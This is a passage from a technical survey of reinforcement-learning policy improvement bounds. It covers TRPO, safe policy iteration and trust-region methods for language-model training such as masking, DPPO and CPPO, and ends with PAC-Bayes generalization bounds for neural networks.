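The other limit does not depend on n. It requires a number of steps ℓ and a fraction δ such that, from any state, the distribution after ℓ steps contains at least a fraction δ of the starting distribution. Then τ₁ ≤ 2ℓ/(1−γ+γ^ℓδ). At γ = 0.99, with ℓ = 10 and δ = 0.5, this gives 43, a real gain, but if ℓ is more than 35 the limit stays above 100 whatever δ is. Nobody knows ℓ or δ for a simulated humanoid, where the condition would have to hold from every posture, including lying face down.

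*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) proves that, in the finite environments it studies, a single mixing time (the time until the starting state barely affects the distribution of the current state) works for all policies. The proof does not show how to find that time, but the paper gets an explicit value by adding a stronger condition called uniform minorization. Under this condition, the next state comes from one fixed distribution with probability at least m, whatever the current state and action.

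This condition also gives a simple limit on τ₁. Two runs can share the draw from the fixed distribution, so they merge with probability at least m at each step, and

τ₁ ≤ 1 + γ(1−m) + γ²(1−m)² + … = 1/(1−γ(1−m)).

For m = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 9.17 for every policy and any number of states. A recommendation system might qualify if each visitor has at least a 10% chance of leaving after every page and the next visitor comes from the same population, but the physics of a robot has no such restart built in. With this limit, the average TV has to be below 0.055 in the best case, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.006, not far from what TRPO uses.

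Queues are an intermediate case. Once a queue empties, its earlier states no longer affect what happens next, but it can grow without limit and so has infinitely many states. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gluzman, 2022) extends the bounds to such environments with a weighted version of the coefficient. In its experiments, PPO finds policies that beat the best known heuristics on several queueing networks. The experiments test these policies but not the bound, which serves as a justification for the method.

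### Bounds on the average reward

Discounting is often a convenience. Researchers train simulated robots with γ = 0.99 and then score them on total reward without a discount. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, therefore bound the long-run average reward directly. Unlike the TRPO and CPO bounds, theirs stays finite without a discount:

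change in average reward ≥ average Ā − 2(κ−1)ε × average TV.

Here Ā is the undiscounted version of the average advantage, and ε is the largest expected absolute advantage in any state. κ is Kemeny's constant, the expected number of steps to reach a state picked at random according to how often the policy visits it. This number is the same from every starting state. The theorem uses the largest κ over all policies.

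A count of states enters this bound as well. κ−1 equals the sum of 1/(1−λ) over the n−1 eigenvalues λ of the policy's transition matrix other than 1. None of these has an absolute value above 1, which makes the real part of each term at least ½. Hence

κ − 1 ≥ (n−1)/2

in every environment, however quickly it forgets. With 201 states the factor is already at least 100, about what CPO's bound has at γ = 0.99. With the same coarse division of the humanoid's states as before, it would be at least 2.5 × 10³⁰. The same sum is an upper limit on τ₁, and a very loose one: if the next state never depends on the present one, τ₁ is 1 and the sum is n−1. Zhang and Ross acknowledge that calculating the penalty is impractical for large problems.

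The theorem also assumes that every policy can eventually reach any state from any other. An irreversible accident breaks this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the environments where a guarantee would matter most.

Their algorithm, ATRPO, replaces the penalty with a tuned KL limit, as TRPO does. They compared the two algorithms on three simulated robots, with ten runs of 10 million steps each. During training, each fall subtracted 100 from the reward, and the robot continued from a random starting state. On the simplest robot, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as ATRPO. On the humanoid, ATRPO's return was 50% higher in tests of up to 1,000 steps and 913% higher in tests of up to 10,000. In ten of the longer tests, the ATRPO humanoid never fell, while TRPO's fell after a median of about 450 steps.

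These gains are large, but they come from optimizing what the test measures. TRPO's best discount factor on the humanoid was 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 steps, so a fall much later has little effect on the objective it optimizes. Nobody computed the bound for any of these updates.

Later work has not removed the dependence on unknown constants. *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient* (2024) measures mixing by a constant whose upper limit is proportional to the number of states. The cube of that constant appears in the bound on the average reward's curvature, which determines how large a gradient step the guarantee allows. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) derives an average-reward bound for constrained problems and describes the policies from its trust-region algorithm as "almost-monotonically improving".

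### Safe policy iteration

In small environments, researchers have used the bound to set the step size. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) introduced safe policy iteration, and Metelli and colleagues extended it. Like conservative policy iteration, safe policy iteration mixes the current policy with a candidate. The surrogate grows in proportion to the mixing weight and the penalty grows with the square of the weight, so one weight maximizes the guaranteed gain. The algorithm uses that weight, switches completely to the candidate if the weight would exceed 1, and stops when it can't guarantee a gain.

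The main test environment is a chain of states in which the agent moves left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. Two states, each a quarter of the way from an end, give a reward of 1. With 50 states, γ = 0.9 and a fully known model, the algorithms needed the following numbers of iterations to reach the best policy.

| Method | Iterations |
|---|---|
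| Ordinary policy iteration, no limit on the step | 1 |
| Safe policy iteration, one weight | 44 |
| Safe policy iteration, one weight per state | over 100 |
| Safe policy iteration, one weight, looser bound | almost 300 |
| Conservative policy iteration | approaches it without ever reaching it |

Every safe step here was a certified improvement, and the tighter bound cut the number of iterations from almost 300 to 44. But the certificate was unnecessary, because ordinary policy iteration with exact values picks the best action in every state. No state then has a negative average advantage, so by the performance difference identity the new policy cannot perform worse than the old one.

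The theoretical guarantee for the whole run is far weaker than the actual result. Metelli and colleagues prove that after N iterations the remaining shortfall is at most 8γ/[NΔ²(1−γ)³], where Δ is the smallest share of visits that any state receives. Uniform starts guarantee that Δ is at least 0.1/50 = 0.002. With that value, the theorem guarantees a shortfall of at most one point, on a scale of 10, only after 1.8 billion iterations.

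A certificate is useful when the values are estimated from samples, because a full switch can then make the policy worse. Metelli and colleagues tested this case on a four-state chain, using the sample sizes their theory requires. The table gives averages over ten runs at their strictest accuracy setting. Total steps are the product of the previous two columns.

| γ | Method | Iterations | Steps per iteration | Total steps | Final return | Best possible |
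|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Conservative | 262 | 1.9 million | 507 million | 1.59 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | Safe, one weight | 16.5 | 1.9 million | 32 million | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | Safe, one weight per state | 15 | 13.3 million | 199 million | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.65 | Conservative | 416 | 1.9 million | 804 million | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| 0.65 | Safe, one weight | 46.5 | 1.9 million | 90 million | 2.16 | 2.57 |
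| 0.65 | Safe, one weight per state | 43 | 13.3 million | 570 million | 2.57 | 2.57 |

These are the clearest cases of certified improvement from sampled data, but each guarantee covers only one iteration. The researchers allowed each estimate a 10% chance of being wrong, so over 15 iterations the permitted failure rates add up to more than 100%. Keeping the total at 10% would take about 1.5 times as many samples, because the sample size grows logarithmically as the permitted failure rate shrinks.

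The total number of steps is harder to justify. A four-state chain with two actions has only 16 deterministic policies. At γ = 0.5, by Hoeffding's inequality, running each policy about 4,600 times for eight steps would identify one within 0.11 of the best, with 90% confidence. That takes about 600,000 steps in total, though it requires running all the bad policies too, which safe policy iteration is designed to avoid.

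The cost also rises steeply with the horizon. Take γ = 0.99 and a candidate with a measured average advantage of 2 points. To confirm with 90% confidence that the true figure is at least 1, the paper's formulas require 53,258 runs of 706 steps, or 38 million steps. If the candidate ever picks an action that the current policy never takes, the guaranteed gain is then

0.01 × 1²/(2 × 0.99 × 4) = 0.0013 points out of 100.

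For larger problems, Metelli and colleagues did not use the sample sizes the theory requires. They tested a 5×5 grid with a trap in the middle and walls that end the run, and blackjack with 260 states, where they set γ to 0.8 to make the penalty less conservative. In both, ordinary policy iteration kept switching between good and worse policies, while the safe versions stabilized, and the most flexible one reached the best behavior on the grid. The cautious steps helped, but with 50 to 1,000 samples per estimate they came with no guarantee. A fixed mixing weight of 0.05, chosen by search, got close to the best result on the grid much sooner.

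Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that these guarantees need accurate values for essentially every state and action, which is a problem for neural networks. Their method, conservative reliable policy iteration, needs only value estimates that never exceed the true values and never decrease from one iteration to the next. The policy can still get worse, but its true value can't fall below any earlier estimate. They prove a lower bound on the gain per step for any class of functions, including neural networks.

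The proof requires an inequality to hold for every state and action. A program can check this in a small inventory problem with a known model, but not on a robot. In the robot experiments, the estimates were "frequently" below the measured returns, so the guarantee did not always hold. The returns matched or beat those of standard methods.

Some theorists have concluded that improvement at every step is the wrong goal. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, shows that conservative policy iteration can have an arbitrarily better guarantee for its final policy than ordinary approximate policy iteration, but may need exponentially more iterations as the permitted error shrinks. Another algorithm in the comparison gets a similar guarantee without the extra iterations. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, prove that a version of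 TRPO for small environments converges to the best policy. Their proof does not rely on each update improving on the last, which allows larger steps than conservative policy iteration takes. Such a theorem does not protect an operator who must run every intermediate policy on a real machine.

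## Long text sequences in language-model training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. In a typical task, the model writes a solution of several thousand tokens to a mathematics problem, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The return is therefore the probability of a correct answer, and no update can change it by more than 1. The calculations below use a scale from 0 to 1 instead of the earlier one from 0 to 100.

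Discounting makes no sense here, because with γ = 0.99 a reward after 4,096 tokens would count for about 10⁻¹⁸ of its face value. Without a discount, the horizon is the length of the response, which is thousands of steps instead of the 100 that γ = 0.99 implies. This longer horizon could be offset if earlier tokens quickly lost their effect on the state, but the state contains the whole text so far, so two responses that differ in one token can never reach the same state again.

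The single reward at the end also makes advantages hard to estimate. GRPO, a common variant of PPO for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same estimated advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average. The theorems, however, use the exact advantage of each token.

Finally, the policy that generates the responses differs slightly from the one that the trainer updates, because labs generate text with fast inference software and compute the updates with separate training software. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) splits this mismatch into two parts. The two programs round numbers differently, so they compute different probabilities from identical weights, and this discrepancy stays roughly constant during training. The inference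 software may also run on weights that are several updates old. This lag biases the next update, which can then enlarge the lag.

They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. When the sampling and training programs matched, test accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. Without correction, it reached 26.4% with a low-precision sampler and fell to 0.2% with a sampler that kept the initial weights throughout. The best corrections they tested restored accuracy to 46.5% for the low-precision sampler but only to 32.0% for the outdated one.

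The penalty in a policy improvement bound measures the distance from the policy that wrote the responses, which is the sampler's version of the model, so it is above zero before the trainer has changed any weights. A positive bound would show only that the new policy is better than the sampler's version, which may be worse than the trainer's previous version.

### The trust region without a discount

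Li and colleagues prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that without a discount (γ = 1), TRPO's trust region contains only the old policy. One could start with a lower γ and raise it towards 1 during training, but they consider this impractical for language models because the rewards are all-or-nothing and come late.

They argue that a positive radius can still keep training stable, and cite GSPO, an algorithm that clips one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. They calculate that its usual setting corresponds to an average total variation distance of about 0.014. Their formula for TRPO's radius, (1−γ)/(8γ), gives that value when γ = 0.90, which is an effective horizon of ten tokens. GSPO's stability is evidence for limiting policy change, but the theorem does not explain why this particular limit works for responses of thousands of tokens.

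The penalty in the bound becomes infinite at γ = 1 partly because the formula assumes that a run never ends. A language model's response has a maximum length, and a version of the bound for finite sequences has a finite penalty.

### Trust Region Masking

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive such a version for a reward between 0 and 1. Let T be the number of tokens and ε the largest TV between the two policies after any text they could have written. The derivation resembles the earlier one for costs in episodes of fixed length. By token t, the distribution of the text so far has drifted by at most (t−1)ε, and the proof allows the changed choice at each token to shift the expected reward by up to 2ε. Multiplying these limits, with a further factor of 2, and adding over all tokens gives

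error ≤ 4ε² × (0 + 1 + … + (T−1)) = 2T(T−1)ε².

If the KL divergence is at most δ at every token, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of T(T−1)δ. For T = 4,096 tokens and δ = 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

The paper then tightens the limit on drift. TV can't exceed 1, so the drift must eventually stop growing. KL divergence adds up across tokens, so by Pinsker's inequality the drift grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. The largest gain comes from using the TV between the two distributions of complete responses, which limits the drift at every token at once.

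The table shows the results for 4,096 tokens and δ = 10⁻⁴. The middle column assumes a KL divergence of 0.01 for the whole response. The last column also assumes that ε is 0.005 and that the TV between complete responses is 0.05.

| Limit on drift | Error limit from KL alone | Error limit with known TV |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by ε per token | 1,677 | 839 |
| The same, but never above 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
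| Square root of the accumulated KL | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| One limit for complete responses | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Another version replaces ε with the average TV at each position. It helps when the two policies differ at only a few tokens, as can happen in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A rounding difference can send a token through a different subnetwork, and the paper describes a case in which one of the two programs gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives the same token 0.001.

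The best result, 4.1, is 409 times smaller than 1,677, and the paper presents it as a non-vacuous bound.

### Checking 4.1 against its own inputs

A penalty of 4.1 is more than four times the largest possible change in return. One of the theorem's inputs already gives a much tighter bound. If the TV between complete responses is 0.05 and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the elementary trajectory limit shows that the return cannot change by more than 0.05. The theorem's penalty is 82 times as large.

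The bound could still be useful if the surrogate were above 4.1, but with these inputs it can't be. The expected reward after any token lies between 0 and 1, so moving a fraction ε of the probability changes it by at most ε, half of what the proof allows. The error is therefore at most

2 × 4,096 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 2.05.

The true change is at most 0.05, so the surrogate is at most 2.10. Subtracting 4.1 gives a lower bound of −2.0 or lower. The return cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous for every update that fits the illustration.

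A typical surrogate would be much smaller than 2.10. The surrogate is the average of the reward times the sum of ρ − 1 over the response, where ρ is the probability ratio that PPO clips at each token. That sum has a mean of zero, so the surrogate is the covariance of the reward and the sum, and can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The reward's standard deviation is at most 0.5. If all ratios stay close to 1, the variance of the sum is about twice the total KL divergence, or 0.02. The surrogate is then at most about 0.5 × √0.02 = 0.07, compared with a penalty of 4.1.

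The per-token KL limit of 10⁻⁴ gives a useful guarantee by itself. Over 4,096 tokens, the KL divergence adds up to at most 0.41, so the total variation distance between complete responses is at most √(0.41/2) = 0.45, and the return cannot fall by more than 0.45.

A better proof could not improve this guarantee by much. Suppose the old model always answers correctly, and an update adds a small chance, at every token, of a fatal mistake that the old model never makes. A KL divergence of 10⁻⁴ allows a chance of 0.0001 per token. The new model gets through all 4,096 tokens without a mistake with probability 0.9999^4096 = 0.66, so its return falls by 0.34. The best possible guarantee from this KL limit alone is therefore a loss of between 0.34 and 0.45.

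### What masking does in training

The algorithm compares the two policies' full probability distributions at every token of a sampled response. If the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any token, the algorithm removes the whole response from the update. Removing only that token would leave the two policies as far apart as before, so the theorem's conditions would still not hold.

Li and colleagues tested masking on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on mathematics problems with GRPO, using different software for sampling and training, and evaluated it on AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American high-school mathematics competition. With PPO's clipping, the mismatch between the two programs grew and the score fell. Masking kept training stable with a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest KL divergence in a response or 0.001 on the average. Looser thresholds of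 0.1 and 0.002, respectively, each failed alone but worked when combined.

The threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the 10⁻⁴ in the illustration. For 4,096 tokens, it raises the classical error limit from 1,677 to about 839,000. In the fatal-mistake example, it allows a mistake with probability 0.049 at every token, so the new model would almost never finish a correct answer. No proof can derive an informative guarantee from this threshold alone for responses of that length. The experiment supports masking as a way to stabilize training but does not demonstrate a certified improvement.

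The revised paper explains that masking cannot make the error limit apply, even if it removes every response that violates the threshold. The theorem requires the KL divergence to stay below the threshold after every text the policies could write, including texts missing from the batch, and masking removes nothing when this condition holds. The paper therefore recommends using the share of accepted responses as a test of the condition, and suggests keeping it above 70%.

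That is a sensible warning level for training but a lenient test of the theorem. A single rejected response refutes the condition, because the model has written a text that violates it. Even if all of 512 independent responses pass, the condition is not proven, since the true rejection rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

The *Trust Region Masking* paper also proves a bound that does not need this condition. This bound subtracts the rejection rate, the TV between complete responses, and an error term for the accepted responses from the surrogate. At a rejection rate of 30%, the surrogate has to exceed 0.3 to outweigh the rejection rate alone.

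Masking also removes long responses more often, since they have more tokens that can violate the threshold. If each token violates it independently with probability 0.0001, masking keeps 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens but only 19% of those with 16,384. Hard problems often need long solutions, so the paper proposes length-neutral variants.

### An average that cannot certify improvement

Qi, Zhou and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove two bounds for finite responses. Let ξ be the largest absolute reward. One bound has the same quadratic form as before:

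J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate − 2ξT(T−1)ε².

The other avoids the square of the length:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate − 4ξD̄.

D̄ is the total variation distance between the old and new policies at each token, summed over the response and averaged over responses sampled from the old policy. The bound has no T² factor because the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over future text can't exceed 1.

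This average-divergence bound can never certify an improvement. At each token, the average of |ρ − 1| is exactly twice the TV. The reward is at most ξ in absolute value, so

surrogate = average of [R × Σ(ρ − 1)] ≤ ξ × average of Σ|ρ − 1| = 2ξD̄.

Subtracting the penalty of 4ξD̄ leaves at most −2ξD̄. The lower bound is therefore zero if the policies are identical on the old policy's responses and negative otherwise, regardless of the task or how good the update is.

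The average-divergence bound isn't a useful limit on losses either, because a simpler limit based on the same measurement is always at least as tight. A lemma in the same paper shows that the TV between complete responses is at most D̄. Since rewards lie between −ξ and ξ, the return cannot fall by more than 2ξD̄.

The quadratic bound can certify an improvement, but only for tiny updates. For rewards between 0 and 1, each token adds at most ε to the surrogate, for a total of at most Tε. This exceeds the penalty of 2T(T−1)ε² only if

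ε < 1/(2(T−1)), or about 1/(2T).

| Tokens | TV per token must be below | KL per token must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4,096 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 16,384 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

The KL column follows from Pinsker's inequality. At these TV limits, two coupled models generate the same complete response about 61% of the time, similar to the discounted case. The sharper constant from the check of 4.1 would only double the permitted TV.

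### What DPPO limits instead

Qi and colleagues propose DPPO, which replaces PPO's clipping of probability ratios with a threshold on divergence. Ratios are a poor measure of change when a vocabulary contains many rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips the update, although less than 1% of the probability has moved. But if a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip the update, although 19% of the probability has moved.

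In its larger experiments, DPPO mostly uses a TV threshold of 0.2 with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. This threshold is about 6,600 times the largest TV at which the quadratic bound can certify anything. If the TV reached 0.2, the penalty would be about 21 million.

DPPO also estimates the TV instead of computing it over the whole vocabulary. One version compares only the probability of the sampled token, and another uses the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. Both can underestimate the true TV, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. In one training run, the top 20 tokens held 99.9% of the probability after 100 steps, so the second version's error was at most about 0.001. That error is small enough for a threshold of 0.2, but it is over 30 times the largest TV the theorem allows for a sequence of 16,384 tokens.

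The experiments nevertheless support limiting divergence. Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Algorithms without a trust region collapsed, even with the very low learning rates common for language models. DPPO stayed stable and came close to 100%.

Another experiment changed the policy from which DPPO measures divergence. Some training code recomputes the old policy's probabilities with the training software and measures divergence from those. When DPPO did this, the mismatch with the sampler grew and training collapsed. According to the theorem, this choice should matter, because the penalty measures the distance from the policy that generated the responses.

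In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with better results. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, it even outperformed baselines that use routing replay, a technique that makes the training software send each token through the same subnetworks that the sampler used.

### Stricter limits for early tokens

A uniform threshold treats a change at the first token like a change at the last, although the first affects everything that follows. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this difference in its bound by multiplying the expected TV at token t by the number of remaining tokens, T−t, in the proof.

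Their algorithm, CPPO, therefore sets a stricter threshold for early tokens than for late ones. It also limits the weighted average TV over every prefix, meaning the text up to each token, so a response that has already drifted gets less room for further change. If the largest TV allowed at any token is ℓ and the limit on the prefix average is b, their theorem gives

J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate − 2ξT(T−1)ℓb.

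Here the product ℓb replaces ε². For one of their models, Mao and colleagues set the first token's threshold to 0.15, relaxed it to 0.1875 by the last token, and limited the prefix average to 0.015. These settings reduce the penalty to an eighth of its value under a uniform threshold of 0.15. For 8,000 tokens and a reward of at most 1, it falls from about 2.9 million to 360,000. The penalty still grows with the square of the sequence length.

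The training results are more impressive. Mao and colleagues compared the methods on four versions of Qwen3 and reported each run's best average score, in percent, on the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions. "Base" marks models without earlier fine-tuning.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B Base | 8B Base | 30B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
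| Masking by largest KL | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| Masking by average KL | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

CPPO and DPPO used the same measure of divergence and the same basic threshold, so the gain comes from how CPPO distributes the permitted change across the response. Mao and colleagues also tested the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same position-dependent thresholds assigned to tokens at random, and it did worse than with the thresholds in order. This is good evidence that the bound is useful as a guide, because the two versions differ only in the order of the thresholds, which is the feature that matters in the proof.

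The theorem needs a limit on the largest divergence, and *Trust Region Masking* proves that a limit on the total cannot replace it. Yet masking by the largest KL divergence did worse than masking by the average on all four models, and on the 30-billion-parameter model its score was less than half as high. That model has a mixture-of-experts design and generated responses of up to 16,000 tokens, so the algorithm may have rejected too many responses for a reason unrelated to their quality.

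### Removing the error instead of bounding it

*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the drift problem with an exact formula. It weights each token's advantage by the prefix ratio, the new policy's probability of the whole text up to that token divided by the old policy's. The average of the weighted sum equals the true change in return. *EPIC* still subtracts a divergence penalty, but only to keep updates small, because there is no drift left to account for.

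This makes the guarantee easy to prove, because the true change minus a positive penalty can't exceed the true change. The guarantee is still hard to use, because the true change has to be estimated from a limited number of responses, and a prefix ratio is a product of thousands of factors. If the T factors for a complete response vary independently around 1, each with variance v, the average squared ratio is (1+v)^T. The usable number of samples is roughly the actual number divided by (1+v)^T.

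For small changes, v is about twice the KL divergence per token. At a KL divergence of 10⁻⁴ and 4,096 tokens, the average squared ratio is 2.3, so 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 440. At 0.001, the average KL threshold in the masking experiment, the average squared ratio is about 3,600, and the effective sample size falls below one. At 0.05, the ratio's average square is around 10¹⁶⁹. The exact formula is practical only for updates much smaller than those in the training experiments.

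The EPIC algorithm modifies the exact formula by taking the t-th root of the prefix ratio at token t, partly to prevent extreme gradients in long responses, and then clipping the result. With these modifications, the formula is no longer tied to the true change in return, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm. In training with outdated samples on a 30-billion-parameter model, EPIC scored 6.5 percentage points higher than GSPO across four mathematics benchmarks.

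Developers of large models use different approaches. The *EPIC* paper lists Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld among the models trained with GSPO, which clips whole responses, and DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 among those trained with GRPO, which clips tokens.

### From guarantees to design rules

The bounds led researchers to focus on the policy that actually generated the data, on changes in probability instead of ratios, and on early tokens. Experiments support each of these design choices. But the bounds have not provided usable values for the thresholds, which researchers still choose by experiment.

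Some papers still promise monotonic improvement. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) presents the classical bound as a formal guarantee and as the motivation for controlling divergence. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) proves monotonic improvement with a bound based on the expected response length instead of the maximum. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* uses the TRPO bound to decide how much noise to add to a model during training. Its condition permits noise only if the guaranteed gain is positive, but the algorithm estimates the relevant quantities from sampled responses.

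Even a valid certificate would cover only the reward used in training, which can rise while the responses get worse. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards from another model that rates responses. Between steps 150 and 450, DPPO raised this reward from 51 to 70, but the trained model's score on AlpacaEval, a separate test of response quality, fell.

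## How generalization bounds for neural networks stopped being vacuous

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples, these bounds were once as uninformative as the bounds behind TRPO and CPO, but some now give useful numbers.

Suppose someone picks a classifier before seeing any data and tests it on m random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true error is at most the measured error plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), with probability 1−δ. For 55,000 images and δ = 0.05, the added term is half a percentage point. But training picks the classifier after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every classifier that training could have picked. With K candidates, the penalty becomes

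√[(ln K + ln(1/δ))/(2m)].

A small network with 471,000 parameters of 32 bits each has about 2^(15 million) possible settings. With 55,000 images, the penalty is 9.75, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 975%.

A subtler count, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a class of networks can label in every possible way. It is typically at least the number of parameters, and a bound based on it is vacuous unless the number of training examples is about as large as the VC dimension. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, report that the best known upper limit on the VC dimension for this network is 26 million. They note that even 72 units in the first layer make such bounds vacuous for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

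### What random labels ruled out

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that a better measure of a network's capacity would not make the bounds meaningful. They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without regularization (techniques that discourage memorizing), it classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they trained the same network on random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images, which it could only have memorized, but 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing.

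A bound that depends only on the network, the training algorithm and the number of images has the same value whether the labels are true or random. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 points, so a correct bound must be at least about that large. It is then useless for the true labels, where the gap is 14 points. The two-state example similarly shows that a better proof can't improve a policy bound without more information.

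Regularization does not solve the puzzle. It raised test accuracy on the true labels only to about 89%, and the network could still memorize random labels when trained with weight decay, a common regularizer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes the puzzle as an algorithm that generalizes well even though its model class is not simple. A useful bound therefore has to depend on some property of the particular network that training found.

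### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds do this with two probability distributions over networks. The prior, P, has to be fixed before seeing the data. The other distribution, Q, can depend on the data in any way, and a network drawn at random from Q classifies each new image. With probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies

KL(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)]/(m−1).

Both errors are averages over Q, and the left side is the KL divergence between two coins whose probabilities of heads are those errors. The bound now depends on how far Q has moved from P instead of on the number of networks.

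Dziugaite and Roy used this theorem to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with more parameters than training examples. They reduced MNIST to two classes, the digits 0–4 and 5–9, and trained a network with 471,000 parameters in the usual way. They then gave every weight its own normal distribution, centered on the trained value, and adjusted the centers and widths by gradient descent to minimize the bound. They centered the prior on the random initial weights. Giving a weight a wide distribution adds little to the KL divergence but raises the training error if the network is sensitive to that weight.

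The final KL divergence was 5,144 and the training error of the randomized network was 2.8%. With δ = 0.025, the right side of the theorem is

(5,144 + 14.6)/54,999 = 0.0938.

The largest true error that satisfies the inequality is 16.1%, since 0.028 × ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 × ln(0.972/0.839) = 0.094. Random guessing would give an error of 50%, and the measured test error was 3.4%. Using Pinsker's inequality instead would have given a bound of 24.5%.

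With random labels, the KL divergence was 201,131, about 39 times as large as with the true labels, and the bound was 135%. The bound therefore distinguishes true labels from random ones, which a parameter count cannot do.

### Better priors and shorter descriptions

The KL divergence is small if the prior already resembles the trained network. The prior must be independent of the data used to compute the bound, but it can depend on other data. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann et al., 2025), which applies PAC-Bayes to trained policies, describes how researchers use this. They train the prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. They can also bound only the difference in error between the final network and a pretrained one, and repeat the procedure over several parts of the data. This difference varies less than the error itself.

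In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) pretrained a network on 20% of their MNIST training set, using all ten digits. The KL divergence was only 4.68, and the bound was 2.28% for a test error of 0.82%. On CIFAR10 they pretrained on 60% or 70% of the data and got a bound of 14.04% for a test error of 11.33%. The KL divergence there was 1.62, or about 2.3 bits, so the network learned almost nothing after pretraining, and the bound is close to an ordinary test on held-out images.

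Another option is a prior that favors networks that compress to short descriptions. With this prior, if a fixed program can reconstruct the network from C bits, the ln K term in the first formula becomes about C × ln 2.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this to get the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They counted each document as one example because tokens in the same document are not independent. They also mixed the model's predictions with a small uniform probability, because the loss could otherwise be infinite. To keep the description short, they trained only a small set of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the model's weights. The bounds extend to models with over 800 million parameters.

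For a GPT-2 model, the bound on the average loss was 12.09 bits per token, equivalent to guessing among 4,360 equally likely tokens instead of all 50,257 in its vocabulary. The bound on the error in predicting the next token was 96.17%, so the model is guaranteed to be right at least 3.8% of the time. A program that always guesses "the" might nearly match that accuracy. Both bounds apply only to the compressed model, and Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that this much compression "cripples model performance".

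Finzi and colleagues get far more examples by treating each token as one, and they use an inequality with a smaller penalty when the loss varies little. With 20 training tokens per parameter, about 3 bits per parameter are then enough. For typical values, they calculate a gap of about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token between the training loss and the guaranteed loss. But their bound covers only new tokens that follow passages in the training set, so it doesn't apply to new documents, which contain different passages.

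*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of internal features it uses, about 10,000 to 25,000, rather than the number of parameters. The table shows bounds in bits per token.

| Source | Data | Model | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
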